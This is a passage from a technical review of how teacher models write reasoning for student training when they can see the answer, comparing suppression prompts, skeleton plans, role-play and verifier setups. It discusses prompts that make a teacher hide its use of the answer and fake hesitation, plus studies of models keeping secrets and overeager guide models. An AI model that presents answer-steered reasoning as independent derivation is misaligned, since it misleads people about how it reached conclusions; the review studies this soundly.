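This explanation fits the evidence, but nobody has tested it directly. The DeepSeek Qwen 7B result counts slightly against it, since that model also had room to improve and still lost 1.5 points from hints on failed problems. But its rationales had no comparable filter and came from the model itself instead of a stronger teacher.

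Answer-conditioned explanations can also help a student trained with reinforcement learning. *ExPO* trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on its own answer-conditioned explanations alongside its unaided attempts. On the hardest of the five MATH levels, the model solved 23% of problems in at least one of four tries. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 2%, and a version that used human-written solutions in place of the explanations reached 12%. On the easiest level, the methods were within five points of one another. When every attempt fails, ordinary reinforcement learning has nothing to reward, but an explanation with some correct steps still gives the student something to learn from. The unaided attempts may also limit the harm from training on explanations, because wrong guesses earn no reward.

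Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, mostly avoided leaking the answer by showing a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model only the first 80% of a human solution, which usually stops short of the answer. They told the model to solve the problem itself. With the partial solution, it solved some problems that it had never solved in 64 unaided attempts, and these made up 5.9% of the training set.

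They then compared a student trained on both guided and unaided rationales with one trained only on unaided ones. The first student scored 60.0% on AIME 2024, against 62.1% for the second, and 47.8% on AIME 2025, against 46.8%. Both scored 31.3% on a harder set. After further reinforcement learning, the first student led by 0.8 to 2.0 points on all three tests. These margins are small, but there is no sign of a loss like the one Lee and colleagues found. A partial solution gives the model ideas to work with, but if it omits the final answer, the model still has to work that out.

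## Instructions that hide the answer, postpone it or replace it with a plan

When a developer has to show the teacher the label, the instructions that go with it can greatly affect how well the student performs. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, an instruction to write reasoning that reaches the label lowered the student's MATH-500 score by 16.2 points. With a different instruction and the label still in view, the drop was as small as 0.7 points. Peng and colleagues found that the common instruction not to reveal the answer barely changed the wording of the rationales and had mixed effects on students. They propose that the teacher write an abstract plan first.

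### Telling the teacher to keep the answer to itself

Suppression prompts are still in use. *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026) includes one for multiple-choice questions. The prompt gives the teacher model the question, the options and the correct answer, and tells it to write reasoning that "reads as if you were solving the question from scratch", with natural uncertainty and self-correction. The reasoning must not state or imply that the teacher had the answer. As in STaR, these rationales replace only the teacher's failed attempts. Another version of the prompt gives the teacher its own failed attempt and the correct option, and the teacher continues the attempt with a correction.

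The prompt in *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) tells the teacher to use the reference answer "privately" to guide its reasoning, while sounding as if it were seeing the problem for the first time. The reasoning is therefore meant to depend on the answer, and only explicit leakage is forbidden.

Instructions to express uncertainty have a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues found that rationales written with a full solution in view contain far fewer words such as "wait" and "perhaps". A prompt can bring those words back, but a teacher that has the answer may put them in places unrelated to where the problem is hard.

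*Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors* (2026) describes a test of what a model does with a private answer. The model explains a maths word problem with a note in its prompt that contains either the correct answer or the correct answer plus one. Either way, it must write as if it were deriving the answer from the problem. The test then cuts the explanation at several points, has the model give an immediate final answer at each, and records the earliest point at which that answer is correct. In the divisibility example, the false note would contain 48, and a model that actually counts the multiples of 15 should still reach 47.

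Peng and colleagues studied suppression prompts in the most detail. As in their anchoring measurements, the questions were requests to a chatbot, and the "label" was a complete reply. They compared a neutral prompt, a plain suppression prompt and a threatening one. All three asked for a Solution section followed by an Explanation section.

The researchers summarise the plain version as an instruction to reason step by step and not reveal the answer until the end. The full prompt is stricter and says three times that the Explanation must not state or hint at any information from the Solution. The threatening version adds that the teacher must show no sign of having "peeked at the Solution" and will be "severely punished by the Almighty Ruler" if anything leaks.

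The prohibition is almost impossible to follow literally. If someone asks which camera lens to buy, any useful reasoning about lenses hints at the one the reply recommends. In the divisibility example, the explanation could not give 47 even in its last line.

The plain suppression prompt also omits the neutral prompt's instructions to reason from the question to the solution and to show logical connections in each step. A difference between the two sets of rationales may therefore not come from the prohibition alone.

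### What the prohibitions changed

Qwen3-4B both wrote and scored the rationales for the anchoring measurements. The lexical measure reflects the words that the rationale and the reply share, the trajectory measure how much the reply helps to predict the rationale, and the probabilistic measure how much the rationale helps to predict the reply. Answer-blind rationales score 0 and the median prompting method scores 50.

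| Prompt | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Plain suppression | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Threatening suppression | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |

Even the surface signs hardly changed, although the prompt repeats the prohibition three times. Trajectory anchoring rose by 5 points, while probabilistic anchoring fell slightly. The threats made almost no further difference.

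An earlier version of the study reported a clearer contrast. Suppression lowered lexical anchoring from 48.5 to 45.3, or to 42.9 with threats, but raised probabilistic anchoring from 37.0 to 43.6, or to 44.4 with threats. Peng and colleagues still state in the conference abstract that suppression increases entropic and probabilistic anchoring, but the revised figures no longer support either increase.

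The researchers also trained four student models, each on 100,000 requests. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the rationales for this experiment, so the anchoring scores above describe different rationales from the ones the students trained on.

Students scored slightly higher with plain suppression than with the neutral prompt in 11 of 12 comparisons on three tests, which cover open-ended requests, emotional intelligence and instructions that a program can check. But plain suppression lowered all four students' scores on MultiChallenge, which tests whether a model can keep track of information and instructions over several turns of a conversation. Qwen3-8B scored 38.2 with the neutral prompt, 35.5 with plain suppression and 33.0 with threats added. MultiChallenge has only 273 conversations, so these drops from the neutral score amount to about 7 and 14 conversations. Chance is a less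 likely explanation because all four students' scores fell, but the students learned from the same rationales, so they aren't independent tests.

Peng and colleagues suggest that suppressed rationales lack the overall coherence that long conversations require. But after training on suppressed rationales, three of the four students did better on EQ-Bench 3, an emotional-intelligence test that also uses several turns. The number of turns therefore can't be the whole explanation.

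### Does forbidding the answer make it more influential?

Peng and colleagues explain the rise in trajectory anchoring by analogy with ironic process theory, which the psychologist Daniel Wegner set out in 1994. People who try not to think of a white bear think of it more easily, because they have to keep checking that they aren't thinking of it. The researchers argue that a teacher that must not reveal the answer similarly has to represent the answer to check each token against it, and that this checking would make the answer more influential.

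The theory predicts a rise in trajectory anchoring, but the rise is much smaller when Qwen3-8B does the scoring. The neutral prompt scores 49.6, plain suppression 50.8 and the threatening version 50.4. The lexical scores are identical to those in the table above, and so are a judge model's ratings of whether each set of rationales leads to the right kind of reply. This suggests that Qwen3-8B rescored the same texts instead of writing new ones. If so, the same rationales show a rise of 5.0 points when one model scores them and 1.2 when another does, and nobody has yet repeated the result with a different teacher.

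The researchers also sort rationales into four groups by their trajectory and probabilistic scores. The "Monitor" group contains rationales that the answer steers strongly but that reveal little about it, the pattern the theory predicts. With Qwen3-8B as the scorer, this group made up 26.3% of rationales under the neutral prompt, 26.6% under plain suppression and 26.8% under threats.

The evidence has a more basic problem. Trajectory anchoring compares a model's uncertainty with and without the answer in its context. The prohibition is in neither context, so the measure can show only that the answer helps to predict the text, not that the model is checking for something it must not write.

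A simpler explanation is that a teacher under a prohibition talks around the answer. The resulting text may be hard to continue without the answer and easy to continue with it, which would raise trajectory anchoring even if the teacher did no extra monitoring. The rise also doesn't appear under every prompt of this type. Two further prompts that Peng and colleagues label as suppression variants had raw trajectory scores of about 0.30, slightly below the neutral prompt's 0.32.

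Peng and colleagues now call the monitoring account a hypothesis and list three predictions that would test it. Under a suppression prompt, the model should attend more to the answer while it writes, a simple classifier should extract information about the answer more easily from the model's internal activity, and altering the parts of that activity that represent the answer should change the text more. They have not run these tests, but others could, because the models are open and the study's public code, *SSR*, includes the prompts and example rationales. For now, the evidence suggests that prohibitions leave the answer's influence about as strong as before, and perhaps slightly stronger.

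### Planning the steps before writing them

Peng and colleagues instead propose structural skeleton-guided reasoning (SSR). The teacher still sees the question and the answer, but it first writes a plan that describes the operations without their results, then follows the plan to write the full reasoning.

Each line of the plan has a tag that names the type of step, followed by a short description. There are eight tags:

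- PLAN: understand the request and its constraints.
- RETR: recall a fact or find it in the context.
- INFR: infer or calculate something.
- EVAL: check an earlier result or assumption.
- SUMM: bring results together.
- BRCH: compare possible approaches.
- RFLX: pause over an important judgement.
- BTRK: go back after a check fails.

The description may read "calculate the ratio" but not "calculate 0.5". The prompt asks for 6 to 12 lines, depending on the task, and for one paragraph of reasoning per line. It also marks lines as high or low priority, so that difficult checks and central judgements get more detail. A shortened plan for the divisibility question might look like this:

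> 1. PLAN: Identify which numbers the question wants counted.
> 2. INFR: Count the multiples of each divisor and add the counts.
> 3. EVAL: Check whether any number appears in both counts.
> 4. INFR: Count those numbers directly and correct the total.

A teacher that follows the fourth line has to count the multiples of 15. If the line said only "Correct the total for the overlap", the teacher could still work backward and get 6 by subtracting 47 from 53. The plan therefore helps only if it is detailed enough to rule out working backward, but that much detail may begin to reveal the answer.

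Peng and colleagues analyse this trade-off with mutual information, the average number of bits that one thing reveals about another. Let $Q$ be the question, $A$ the answer, $S$ the skeleton and $R$ the full rationale. Then

$$I(R; A \mid Q) \;\le\; I(S; A \mid Q) + I(R; A \mid Q, S)$$

The first term on the right is the information the skeleton carries about the answer. With eight possible tags, each step's tag carries at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, so the tags in a 12-step plan carry at most 36 bits. The step descriptions and the number of steps can add more.

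36 bits is very little information about a chatbot reply hundreds of words long, but it is plenty to encode an ordinary label. An AIME answer, for example, is a whole number from 0 to 999, which takes about 10 bits, so four tags have more than enough capacity to encode it. A teacher is unlikely to use the tags as a code, but the limit on their capacity gives no protection when labels are short.

The second term is what the full rationale reveals beyond the skeleton. The teacher still has access to the answer when it writes the full rationale, so the researchers cannot put a useful limit on this term. They say that any overall reduction has to be shown by experiment.

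In the main experiment, the skeleton prompt scored 30.3 on lexical anchoring, 33.3 on trajectory anchoring and 40.8 on probabilistic anchoring. All three are well below the neutral prompt's scores, but answer-blind rationales score 0, so about 70% of the original gap in trajectory anchoring remains. With Qwen3-8B as the scorer, trajectory anchoring fell only from 49.6 to 43.4. A judge model found that 98.9% of the rationales still led to the same kind of reply as the reference, so the lower scores don't seem to come from off-topic rationales.

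The researchers swapped the answer for a different one, had the teacher write the rationale again, and measured how much the text changed. Measured by shared word sequences, the change was 0.812 under the neutral prompt and 0.799 under the skeleton prompt. Measured by shared content words, it was 0.903 and 0.856. Some of this change could occur even if the teacher wrote twice from the same answer. But the small differences between the prompts suggest the skeleton removes only a little of the rationale's dependence on the answer. The researchers did not report a version that hides the answer while the teacher writes the full rationale.

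The skeleton also changes when information about the answer appears. A tenth of the way through, rationales written from a skeleton had increased the reply's predictability, measured in bits per token, by about twice as much as neutral ones had. They were still ahead at the halfway point and fell behind only later. A plan written with the reply in view can presumably reveal the reply's general shape early, even if it names none of the contents.

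In one printed example, a user asks why teenage girls become fixated on the private lives of women footballers, then asks about "shipping" (imagining two people as a couple). The neutral rationale includes a step to identify key themes "from the Provided Response", which is explicit leakage. The suppressed rationale doesn't mention the response, but goes quickly to "the key differentiator", as if the conclusion were already settled. The skeleton rationale starts from how the user has narrowed the question. The three scored 3.0, 3.5 and 5.0 out of 5 on whether the reasoning could stand by itself.

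### Students trained on planned rationales

Prompted teachers don't always follow the format. They sometimes omit tags or put results in the skeleton, so Peng and colleagues also trained a teacher to use it. Qwen3-Max first wrote ordinary rationales from the questions and answers. Qwen3-235B divided these into steps, tagged them and rewrote each step as a description without results. A copy of Qwen3-235B then trained on two tasks, writing the skeleton $S^*$ from the question and answer, and writing the rationale $R^*$ from all three:

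$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_\theta(S^* \mid Q, A) \;-\; \log p_\theta(R^* \mid Q, A, S^*)$$

This trained teacher wrote 100,000 new rationales for the students. The researchers call the method distilled SSR.

The table gives the results with Qwen3-8B as the student. ArenaHard consists of difficult open-ended requests, and IFEval checks whether a model follows exact instructions, such as those on length and format.

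| Rationales from | ArenaHard | EQ-Bench 3 | IFEval | MultiChallenge | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 50.8 | 76.4 | 80.0 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Plain suppression | 51.5 | 77.5 | 81.2 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| Threatening suppression | 52.8 | 78.3 | 81.5 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| Skeleton prompt | 56.3 | 82.6 | 82.9 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Distilled skeleton | 59.5 | 86.1 | 83.7 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

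The skeleton prompt beat the neutral and suppression prompts on every test here, and the distilled version did better still. Results for the other three students followed the same order on the first four tests. The gain from distillation may come partly from a better teacher, since the training examples for distillation started as rationales by Qwen3-Max, which also wrote the reference replies.

Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 58.1 on GPQA-Diamond and 70.0 on AIME, and every training set lowered both scores. Training on rationales from the neutral prompt cut its AIME score by more than half, and the best method in the table recovered less than a third of that loss. A different trained teacher raised the AIME score only to 45.0. The larger Qwen3-32B lost less on AIME, falling from 73.3 to 56.7 with rationales from either the neutral or the skeleton prompt. With the distilled version, it scored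 59.2 on AIME and 65.2 on GPQA-Diamond, where its untrained score was slightly lower at 64.1.

Peng and colleagues attribute the losses to the training data, which contained little competition-level mathematics. The length of the rationales may also have mattered. Those in their anchoring experiments averaged about 350 to 380 tokens, whereas reasoning models often write thousands of tokens on an AIME problem. If the training rationales were similarly short, 100,000 of them could easily have taught the student to stop too soon. No student in the table trained on answer-blind rationales for the same requests, so the results don't measure the leakage penalty.

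The researchers also removed parts of the distilled method one at a time. Mixing the planning with the reasoning, instead of finishing the plan first, caused the largest loss. It lowered the ArenaHard score from 59.5 to 52.2, close to the neutral prompt's 50.8. Removing the step descriptions lowered it to 53.4, and removing the tags lowered it to 55.8. The GPQA-Diamond scores fell in the same order. This is reasonable evidence that planning first helps students on open-ended tasks, but it doesn't show that planning helps by making the rationales depend less on the answer, because a plan could also make them better organised.

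A stricter instruction, which required each paragraph to develop a specific uncertainty, constraint or piece of evidence from its line in the plan, lowered trajectory anchoring from 33.3 to 27.8 but raised probabilistic anchoring from 40.8 to 44.1. It also raised the share of simple requests with rationales longer than 300 tokens from 45.3% to 67.2%. In another variant, the teacher filled in a form with a field for each step, and a program turned the fields into prose. More than half of the resulting paragraphs had only one sentence, compared with 2.3% when the teacher wrote the prose itself.

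### Asking for a derivation with the label in view

Lee and colleagues tested the instructions below on mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers. The teacher's prompt always included the label. The penalties are for MATH-500, with Qwen3-8B as both teacher and student.

| Instruction | Leakage penalty (points) |
|---|---|
| Reason toward the answer | 16.2 |
| Derive-first | 4.3 |
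| Final-check | 1.3 |
| Out-of-band | 0.7 |

The first instruction, used in the main experiment, asks for the reasoning that reaches the label. Derive-first tells the teacher to derive the answer from scratch and reveal it only at the end. Final-check and out-of-band are neutral instructions, which leave the label visible without asking the teacher to argue for it. Final-check, as its name suggests, limits the label's use to a check at the end. "Out-of-band" is an engineering term for information sent separately from the main signal, which suggests that the label here is kept separate from the problem.

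Most of the harm therefore came from asking the model to reach the label rather than from showing it the label. Derive-first removed nearly three quarters of the penalty without discarding any examples. Its rationales still stated the answer early more often than answer-blind ones, but less often than those from the original instruction. The remaining penalty of 4.3 points is close to the 5.2 points left when the researchers took the rationales that stated the answer early and deleted the first line that did so. Both changes reduce early answers, but neither stops the label from influencing the other steps.

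The penalties for the two neutral instructions differ by 0.6 points, or three of the 500 test problems, which is too little to rank them. The students trained on their rationales also used a slightly different memory-saving setup from the answer-blind student. Another answer-blind student, trained once with that same setup, scored 96.2% instead of 95.1%. Compared with that student, the two penalties would be about a point larger, but still far below 16.2 points.

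The penalty for derive-first does seem larger than those for the neutral instructions. This could support the monitoring theory, since derive-first is the only one of the three that explicitly tells the teacher to hold the answer back until the end. But the instructions also differ in other wording, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

The choice of problems limits how far the result generalizes, because the main experiment used only problems that the teacher had also solved without the label. On these problems, the teacher can follow an instruction to derive the answer without using the label.

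If a teacher can't solve a problem unaided and follows an instruction to derive the answer before stating it, it will often reach a wrong answer, and the correctness filter will discard the attempt. The rationales that survive may include sound derivations that the label helped the teacher find. But they may also include backward reasoning with the answer moved to the end, which neither the filter nor the answer-first rate would detect. We need an experiment on problems the teacher can't solve unaided to find out how common each is.

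### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Peng and colleagues' short description of suppression sounds almost the same as Lee and colleagues' description of derive-first. Both methods instruct the teacher to reason and to reveal the answer only at the end. Lee and colleagues found a large improvement, but Peng and colleagues found small gains on some tests, losses on one and slightly higher trajectory anchoring.

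The full derive-first prompt puts the answer after the reasoning, so the reasoning can reach 47 and state it. Peng and colleagues' full prompt puts the solution before the explanation and bars the explanation from including any of the solution's contents. It gives the teacher no other way to reach the answer.

The tasks may matter even more. A maths problem determines its answer, so a capable teacher can reach it without using the label. A request for advice has many good replies, so a teacher that ignored the reference reply would probably reason its way to a different one, and the rationale would then not match the reply that follows it in the training data. In Peng and colleagues' setting, the rationale therefore has to depend partly on the answer, regardless of the prompt. In mathematics, the correctness filter also removes derivations that go wrong, but there is no equivalent for open-ended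 requests.

The studies also use different baselines. Lee and colleagues measure accuracy relative to answer-blind training, which shows how much harm remains with each instruction. Peng and colleagues compare each prompt with their neutral prompt, so it is unclear how much harm there was to repair. Peng and colleagues also trained their students for much longer. Each student made four passes over 100,000 examples in batches of 256, or about 1,560 weight updates, compared with about 20 in Lee and colleagues' main experiment.

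The anchoring results do not contradict the accuracy results either. Lee and colleagues did not measure trajectory anchoring, and derive-first may have left it unchanged. Like deleting the first answer line, an instruction that only delays the answer could improve the student while leaving much of the dependence on the answer in place.

In both studies, giving the teacher a constructive task, such as deriving the answer or writing a plan, worked better than the instruction it was meant to replace. Prohibitions alone gave mixed results. This is a plausible guide for writing prompts, but the two studies used different tasks and measures. Peng and colleagues did not try derive-first on chatbot requests, and Lee and colleagues did not try skeletons on mathematics.

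## Asking the teacher to play someone who does not know the answer

A role-play prompt casts the teacher as someone who does not know the answer. Like other constructive instructions, it describes the text to write rather than the text to avoid.

### What a role adds to a prohibition

In this role, the teacher writes as someone partway through the problem who knows the question but not the label. It can express doubt, try an idea and correct it, which a model explaining a known answer has little reason to do.

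Asking the teacher to play someone who does not know the answer could plausibly bring the rationale closer to what a model that had not seen the answer would write, because the prompt looks more like the start of someone thinking aloud than the start of an answer key.

In the divisibility example, a plain hint can lead the teacher to take off 6 "because that leaves 47", and a prohibition may only change the stated reason to "for the overlap". A role-play prompt might be "The answer key says 47, but you are a student who has not seen it. Think aloud." Here is an invented output:

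> Okay, 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5. So 53? Wait, 15 is in both lists, so I've counted some numbers twice. Maybe 5 of them? That would leave 48, which feels a bit high. Let me try 6. That gives 47, which looks right.

The role-play output is better in one way: the student notices that 15 is in both lists, which anyone could discover from the question. But nothing in the question makes 48 "a bit high". The teacher rejects 48 because the key gives 47, and if the key had been 48, the same character would probably have stopped at 5. The rationale never mentions the key, gives its answer last and passes the correctness filter, but its decisive step still depends on the label.

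The same prompt could produce a student who lists 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90 and counts six. The role allows both rationales and doesn't make the sound one more likely.

### Hesitation without evidence

The teacher can make its character hesitate in a way that looks like discovering the answer. Suppose that in every training example the character first favours a wrong diagnosis, then writes "wait" and switches to the right one, even though the rationale contains no evidence to separate the three possible diagnoses.

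A student that learns this pattern will start with the right diagnosis one time in three and then abandon it. Two times in three it will start with a wrong diagnosis and switch to one of the other two, which is right half the time. Its accuracy is $\tfrac23 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac13$, the same as guessing. If the character had switched because of a blood test result, the student could have learned something useful from the switch.

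*A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a related failure on puzzles that require trying possibilities and backing out of dead ends. Fine-tuning on written-out searches taught models the surface form of a check, "a verdict decoupled from its evidence". None of the models tested, from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, reproduced the search. If records of real searches can fail to teach searching, invented records seem unlikely to do better.

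In medicine, *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) audited individual steps in rationales from models trained on a teacher's reasoning. Errors became more common in every kind of step, especially those that introduce or weigh a possible diagnosis. Filtering by the final answer did not solve the problem. A role-playing teacher would put most of its hesitation in these diagnostic steps, but the audit covers this kind of training in general, so it doesn't show whether role-play makes them better or worse.

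### Roles in medical datasets

Medical datasets use several kinds of role, which differ in what the teacher sees and in what it has to pretend.

In this approach, the teacher is given the answer but must behave as if it didn't know it. *Lingshu* (2025), which presents a medical model for text and images, made some of its training data this way, giving GPT-4o the answer and instructing it to assume the answer was unknown and simulate a diagnosis. The paper acknowledges that some of the rationales may still be post-hoc. For image captions, it used a plain prohibition instead, giving the model the name of the disease and telling it to "never mention that this information has been given".

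The prompt for *ReasonMed* (2025), a medical reasoning dataset, begins "You are a highly knowledgeable medical expert". It then asks the model to restate the question, weigh each option and rule out the ones that don't fit. The prompt doesn't include the label, so the model isn't pretending not to know the answer, and the rationale is answer-blind.

*Baichuan-M1* (2025) describes a mixed procedure for another medical model. The teacher first answers a question without the source document, then revises its answer with the document in view, and then combines the two versions into reasoning that "mirrors the full thought process of medical experts". The first attempt is unaided, but if the teacher uses the document to correct it, the finished text can present that correction as the expert's own second thought.

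The teacher can play **a person whose decision is already on record**, explaining the decision from a point before the person made it. The prompt in *MedCaseReasoning* (2025) comes close to this. It gives the model a patient's case, the final diagnosis and a list of reasoning points from the published case report, each with a supporting quotation. The model must turn the points into a present-tense narrative, "as you are considering each potential diagnosis", without adding reasoning of its own.

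Requiring every point to come from the report limits what the model can invent. But doctors usually write case reports after they know the diagnosis, so the points may reflect hindsight. For a decision with no written reasons, such as a purchase, the teacher would have to invent the motives as well.

One model attempts the question, and a second model, which has the label, judges or guides the attempt. The first model doesn't need to pretend it doesn't know the answer, because the label is not in its input.

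### HuatuoGPT-o1 and the two-role arrangement

HuatuoGPT-o1 is a medical reasoning model from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, turned multiple-choice exam questions into open-ended ones and generated rationales with GPT-4o as follows:

1. The solver answers from the question alone.
2. A separate call to GPT-4o, the verifier, compares the answer with the label and returns only true or false.
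3. If the verdict is false, the solver receives its own reasoning back and learns that the conclusion is wrong. It also gets one of four instructions, chosen at random: backtrack, explore a new path, verify the reasoning or correct it.
4. After three failed revisions the search restarts, and after three failed searches the question is dropped.
5. A further prompt rewrites the successful search as a natural train of thought, with words such as "hmm" and "wait".

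This is a two-role arrangement in which none of the solver's published prompts contains the label, although the released code may include variants that the paper doesn't describe. The step 3 prompt does involve some pretence. It includes the claim that someone has "manually reviewed the reasoning", although the reviewer was GPT-4o, and the instruction "Your 'Verification' results must align with mine." The solver must therefore write a check that fails, even if it can't find the mistake.

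*Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs through Medical Verifiable Problems* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the paper, reports that 62% of the rationales in the training set came from searches whose first answer was right. Another 19% needed one revision, 12% needed two and 7% needed three. The searches found no usable rationale for about 4% of the questions.

In one printed example, a 51-year-old man has an enlarged heart and an irregular heartbeat. The solver gave the cause as alcohol, then poor blood supply to the heart, then alcohol again, and finally the irregular heartbeat itself, which matched the label. In the rewritten rationale, the first change of answer begins "But wait — let's pause and re-evaluate this." The verifier's rejection prompted that change, but a student will read it as the thinker's own doubt.

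The student has no verifier when it answers new questions, so it must learn when to reconsider an answer. Reinforcement learning may help, because it rewards reconsidering when that leads to a right answer. Fine-tuning on 20,000 of these rationales raised an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, from 58.7% to 69.0%. Doubling the number of rationales raised it only to 69.6%, while using the extra questions for reinforcement learning instead raised it to 72.6%.

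### Why separating the information differs from acting ignorant

When the label is in the teacher's input, it can influence every token, even if the teacher is told to ignore it. In a two-role arrangement, only one model sees the label, so the label can reach the solver only through that model's messages. Developers can record those messages, check them for leaks and restrict what they may contain.

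HuatuoGPT-o1's verdicts are very restrictive. A single search can succeed at the first answer, succeed after one, two or three revisions, or fail. With only five possible outcomes, the solver's raw reasoning $R$ can carry very little information about the answer $A$ beyond what the question $Q$ already reveals:

$$I(R; A \mid Q) \le \log_2 5 \approx 2.3 \text{ bits}$$

This limit applies before the correctness filter chooses which searches to keep. An open-ended diagnosis usually takes far more than 2.3 bits to specify, but a choice among four options takes only 2. Removing the original options therefore made the answer much easier to keep secret, because a solver that had seen them could have found it by elimination after three rejections.

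The final rewrite weakens this separation. The rewriting prompt omits the label but includes the whole successful search, which ends with the verified answer. The rewriting model can use that hindsight to make early doubts sound wiser or wrong turns shorter. It also has instructions to make the reasoning "richer" and "more detailed". A stricter method would leave the solver's text unchanged, or accept only edits that don't change its reasons.

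Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave the informed model much more freedom in their work on *Citrus*, a medical model from the online healthcare company JD Health. A reasoning model proposes diagnoses and tries to connect each one to the patient's symptoms. A reflection model, which has the correct answer, evaluates the reasoning model's steps and "subtly guides it toward the correct answer, without directly providing the solution". Another prompt then turns the exchange into a first-person thought process, which includes transitions such as "wait" and must keep the correct answer.

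A written comment can reveal the whole label, unlike a true-or-false verdict. "Consider the thyroid again" might be a useful hint if twenty diagnoses are plausible, but it gives the solver the answer if only one of them involves the thyroid.

Models tend to interrupt too early and too often when guiding another model. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), four models watched a weaker model work through 1,500 problems in mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers, and could interrupt once with a message. They did so in 90% of cases, on average after seeing 18% of the weaker model's reasoning. GPT-5.2 interrupted 98% of the attempts that would have succeeded without help. People who did the same job on brain teasers interrupted later and less often, and were more likely to give a targeted hint than a complete solution.

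The models intervened less often when they could see the whole attempt and whether its answer was right. They did so in 54% of all cases and in fewer than 3% of successful attempts. Their messages turned a right answer into a wrong one in 1.2% of interventions, down from 5.4%. This suggests that, when generating rationales, the guide should wait until the solver has finished an attempt, as HuatuoGPT-o1's verifier does.

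A rise in the solver's accuracy doesn't show that the guide withheld the answer. In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 had the correct answers to 300 questions and guided GPT-4o through two rounds of dialogue. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 44% to 60%, and to 73% when a team of models guided it. These gains could have come from good teaching or from revealed answers.

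*SNEAK* (2026) tests how well models communicate without giving away a secret. One model must hint at a secret word without revealing it, and another tries to identify the word from the hint and a list of candidates. Developers could use a similar test to check whether the guide's comment leaks the label. They would give an outside model the comment and a list of plausible answers, but not the solver's reasoning. The comment leaks if the model picks the label much more often with the comment than without it.

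### How well models keep a known answer secret

Tutoring directly tests whether a model that knows an answer can stay in a role that requires it not to tell. Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026), in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, gave tutor models the solutions to school-level maths problems. The tutors had to guide a student without revealing the final answer, while the student tried various kinds of pressure to get it. Under the most effective kind, tutors revealed the answer in 74% of conversations on average, after about five turns.

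Zhao and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which ChatGPT revealed the solution in 66% of tutoring interactions. They found that leakage fell when the tutor planned its reply first, or when a second model checked the reply and a third rewrote it if necessary.

These figures don't measure how often a role-playing teacher uses the label. No student is pressing it for the answer, and its rationale is supposed to end with the answer. However, the correctness filter favours rationales that use the label, because it discards those in which the character reasons without it and gets the question wrong.

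Suppose that, on a hard question, the teacher ignores the label in 90% of its attempts and gets the right answer in 5% of those. In the other 10%, the label steers the reasoning, and the answer always matches. Out of 1,000 rationales, 45 unsteered and 100 steered ones pass the filter, so 69% of those that pass were steered. On an easy question that the teacher solves 90% of the time unaided, 810 unsteered and 100 steered rationales pass, and the steered share falls to 11%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a teacher that usually stays in role can still produce mostly steered data on hard questions, where developers most want to use the label.

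A model may use a secret even if it never reveals it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) studied models trained to give hints about a secret word without revealing it. Researchers can estimate which words one of a model's middle layers makes most probable, and in these models those words often included the secret word. The models learned the word in training, whereas a role-playing teacher gets the label from its prompt. But the result shows that leaving a word out of the text doesn't remove it from the calculation that produces the text.

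### What a fair comparison would test

Good results from a model trained on role-played rationales don't show that the role helped. Wang and colleagues raised a 70-billion-parameter model's MedQA score from 77.1% to 84.1% by adding a training stage with 60,000 dual-expert rationales. With 130,000 rationales, the model reached 83.7%. These comparisons vary the training stages and the amount of data, but not whether the reflection model sees the answer or how the rationales present the answer. Lin and colleagues' RAVR combines a role-play prompt with a KL penalty, so its scores don't isolate the effect of the role either.

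Lee and colleagues' comparison of instructions is closer to what we need. The derive-first instruction removed most of the leakage penalty, but it gave the teacher a procedure to follow rather than a character to play. If a role-play prompt also includes "work it out from scratch", its benefit might come entirely from that phrase.

A fair test would use the same teacher and the same questions for four sets of rationales, with and without the role and with and without the label. If $P$ is the leakage penalty, the benefit of the role is

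$$P_{\text{no role}} - P_{\text{role}}$$

The two answer-blind sets are necessary because a role could improve rationales even when there is no label to hide. For example, *ReasonMed*'s expert prompt includes an instruction to review every option carefully. The instructions should otherwise be identical, and the sets should match in size and, as far as possible, in rationale length.

A fifth set of rationales could come from two roles, with the solver's text left unedited. The researchers should also run the label-aware prompts with deliberately wrong labels to see whether the character follows the evidence or the supplied label. They would need to report results separately for questions the teacher can solve unaided and those it can't. The second group may have too few answer-blind rationales for a matched comparison, so the practical test is whether adding role-played rationales improves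 a student trained on everything else.

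## Filtering the rationales, training the teacher or withholding the label

A better prompt changes how the teacher uses the label, but it can't guarantee that the teacher derives the answer. The main alternatives are to withhold the label, filter the rationales, or train the teacher.

### Sampling without the label

The simplest alternative is to give the teacher only the question and let it try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. For a question that the teacher solves 2% of the time, 64 attempts give $1 - 0.98^{64} \approx 0.73$, so about 73% of such questions get at least one usable rationale. Raising that to 95% takes 149 attempts. If the success rate is 0.1%, reaching 95% takes almost 3,000 attempts.

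Lee and colleagues recommend withholding the label because it needs no extra components and avoids the leakage penalty. For questions the teacher can solve in a few attempts, there is little reason to use another method.

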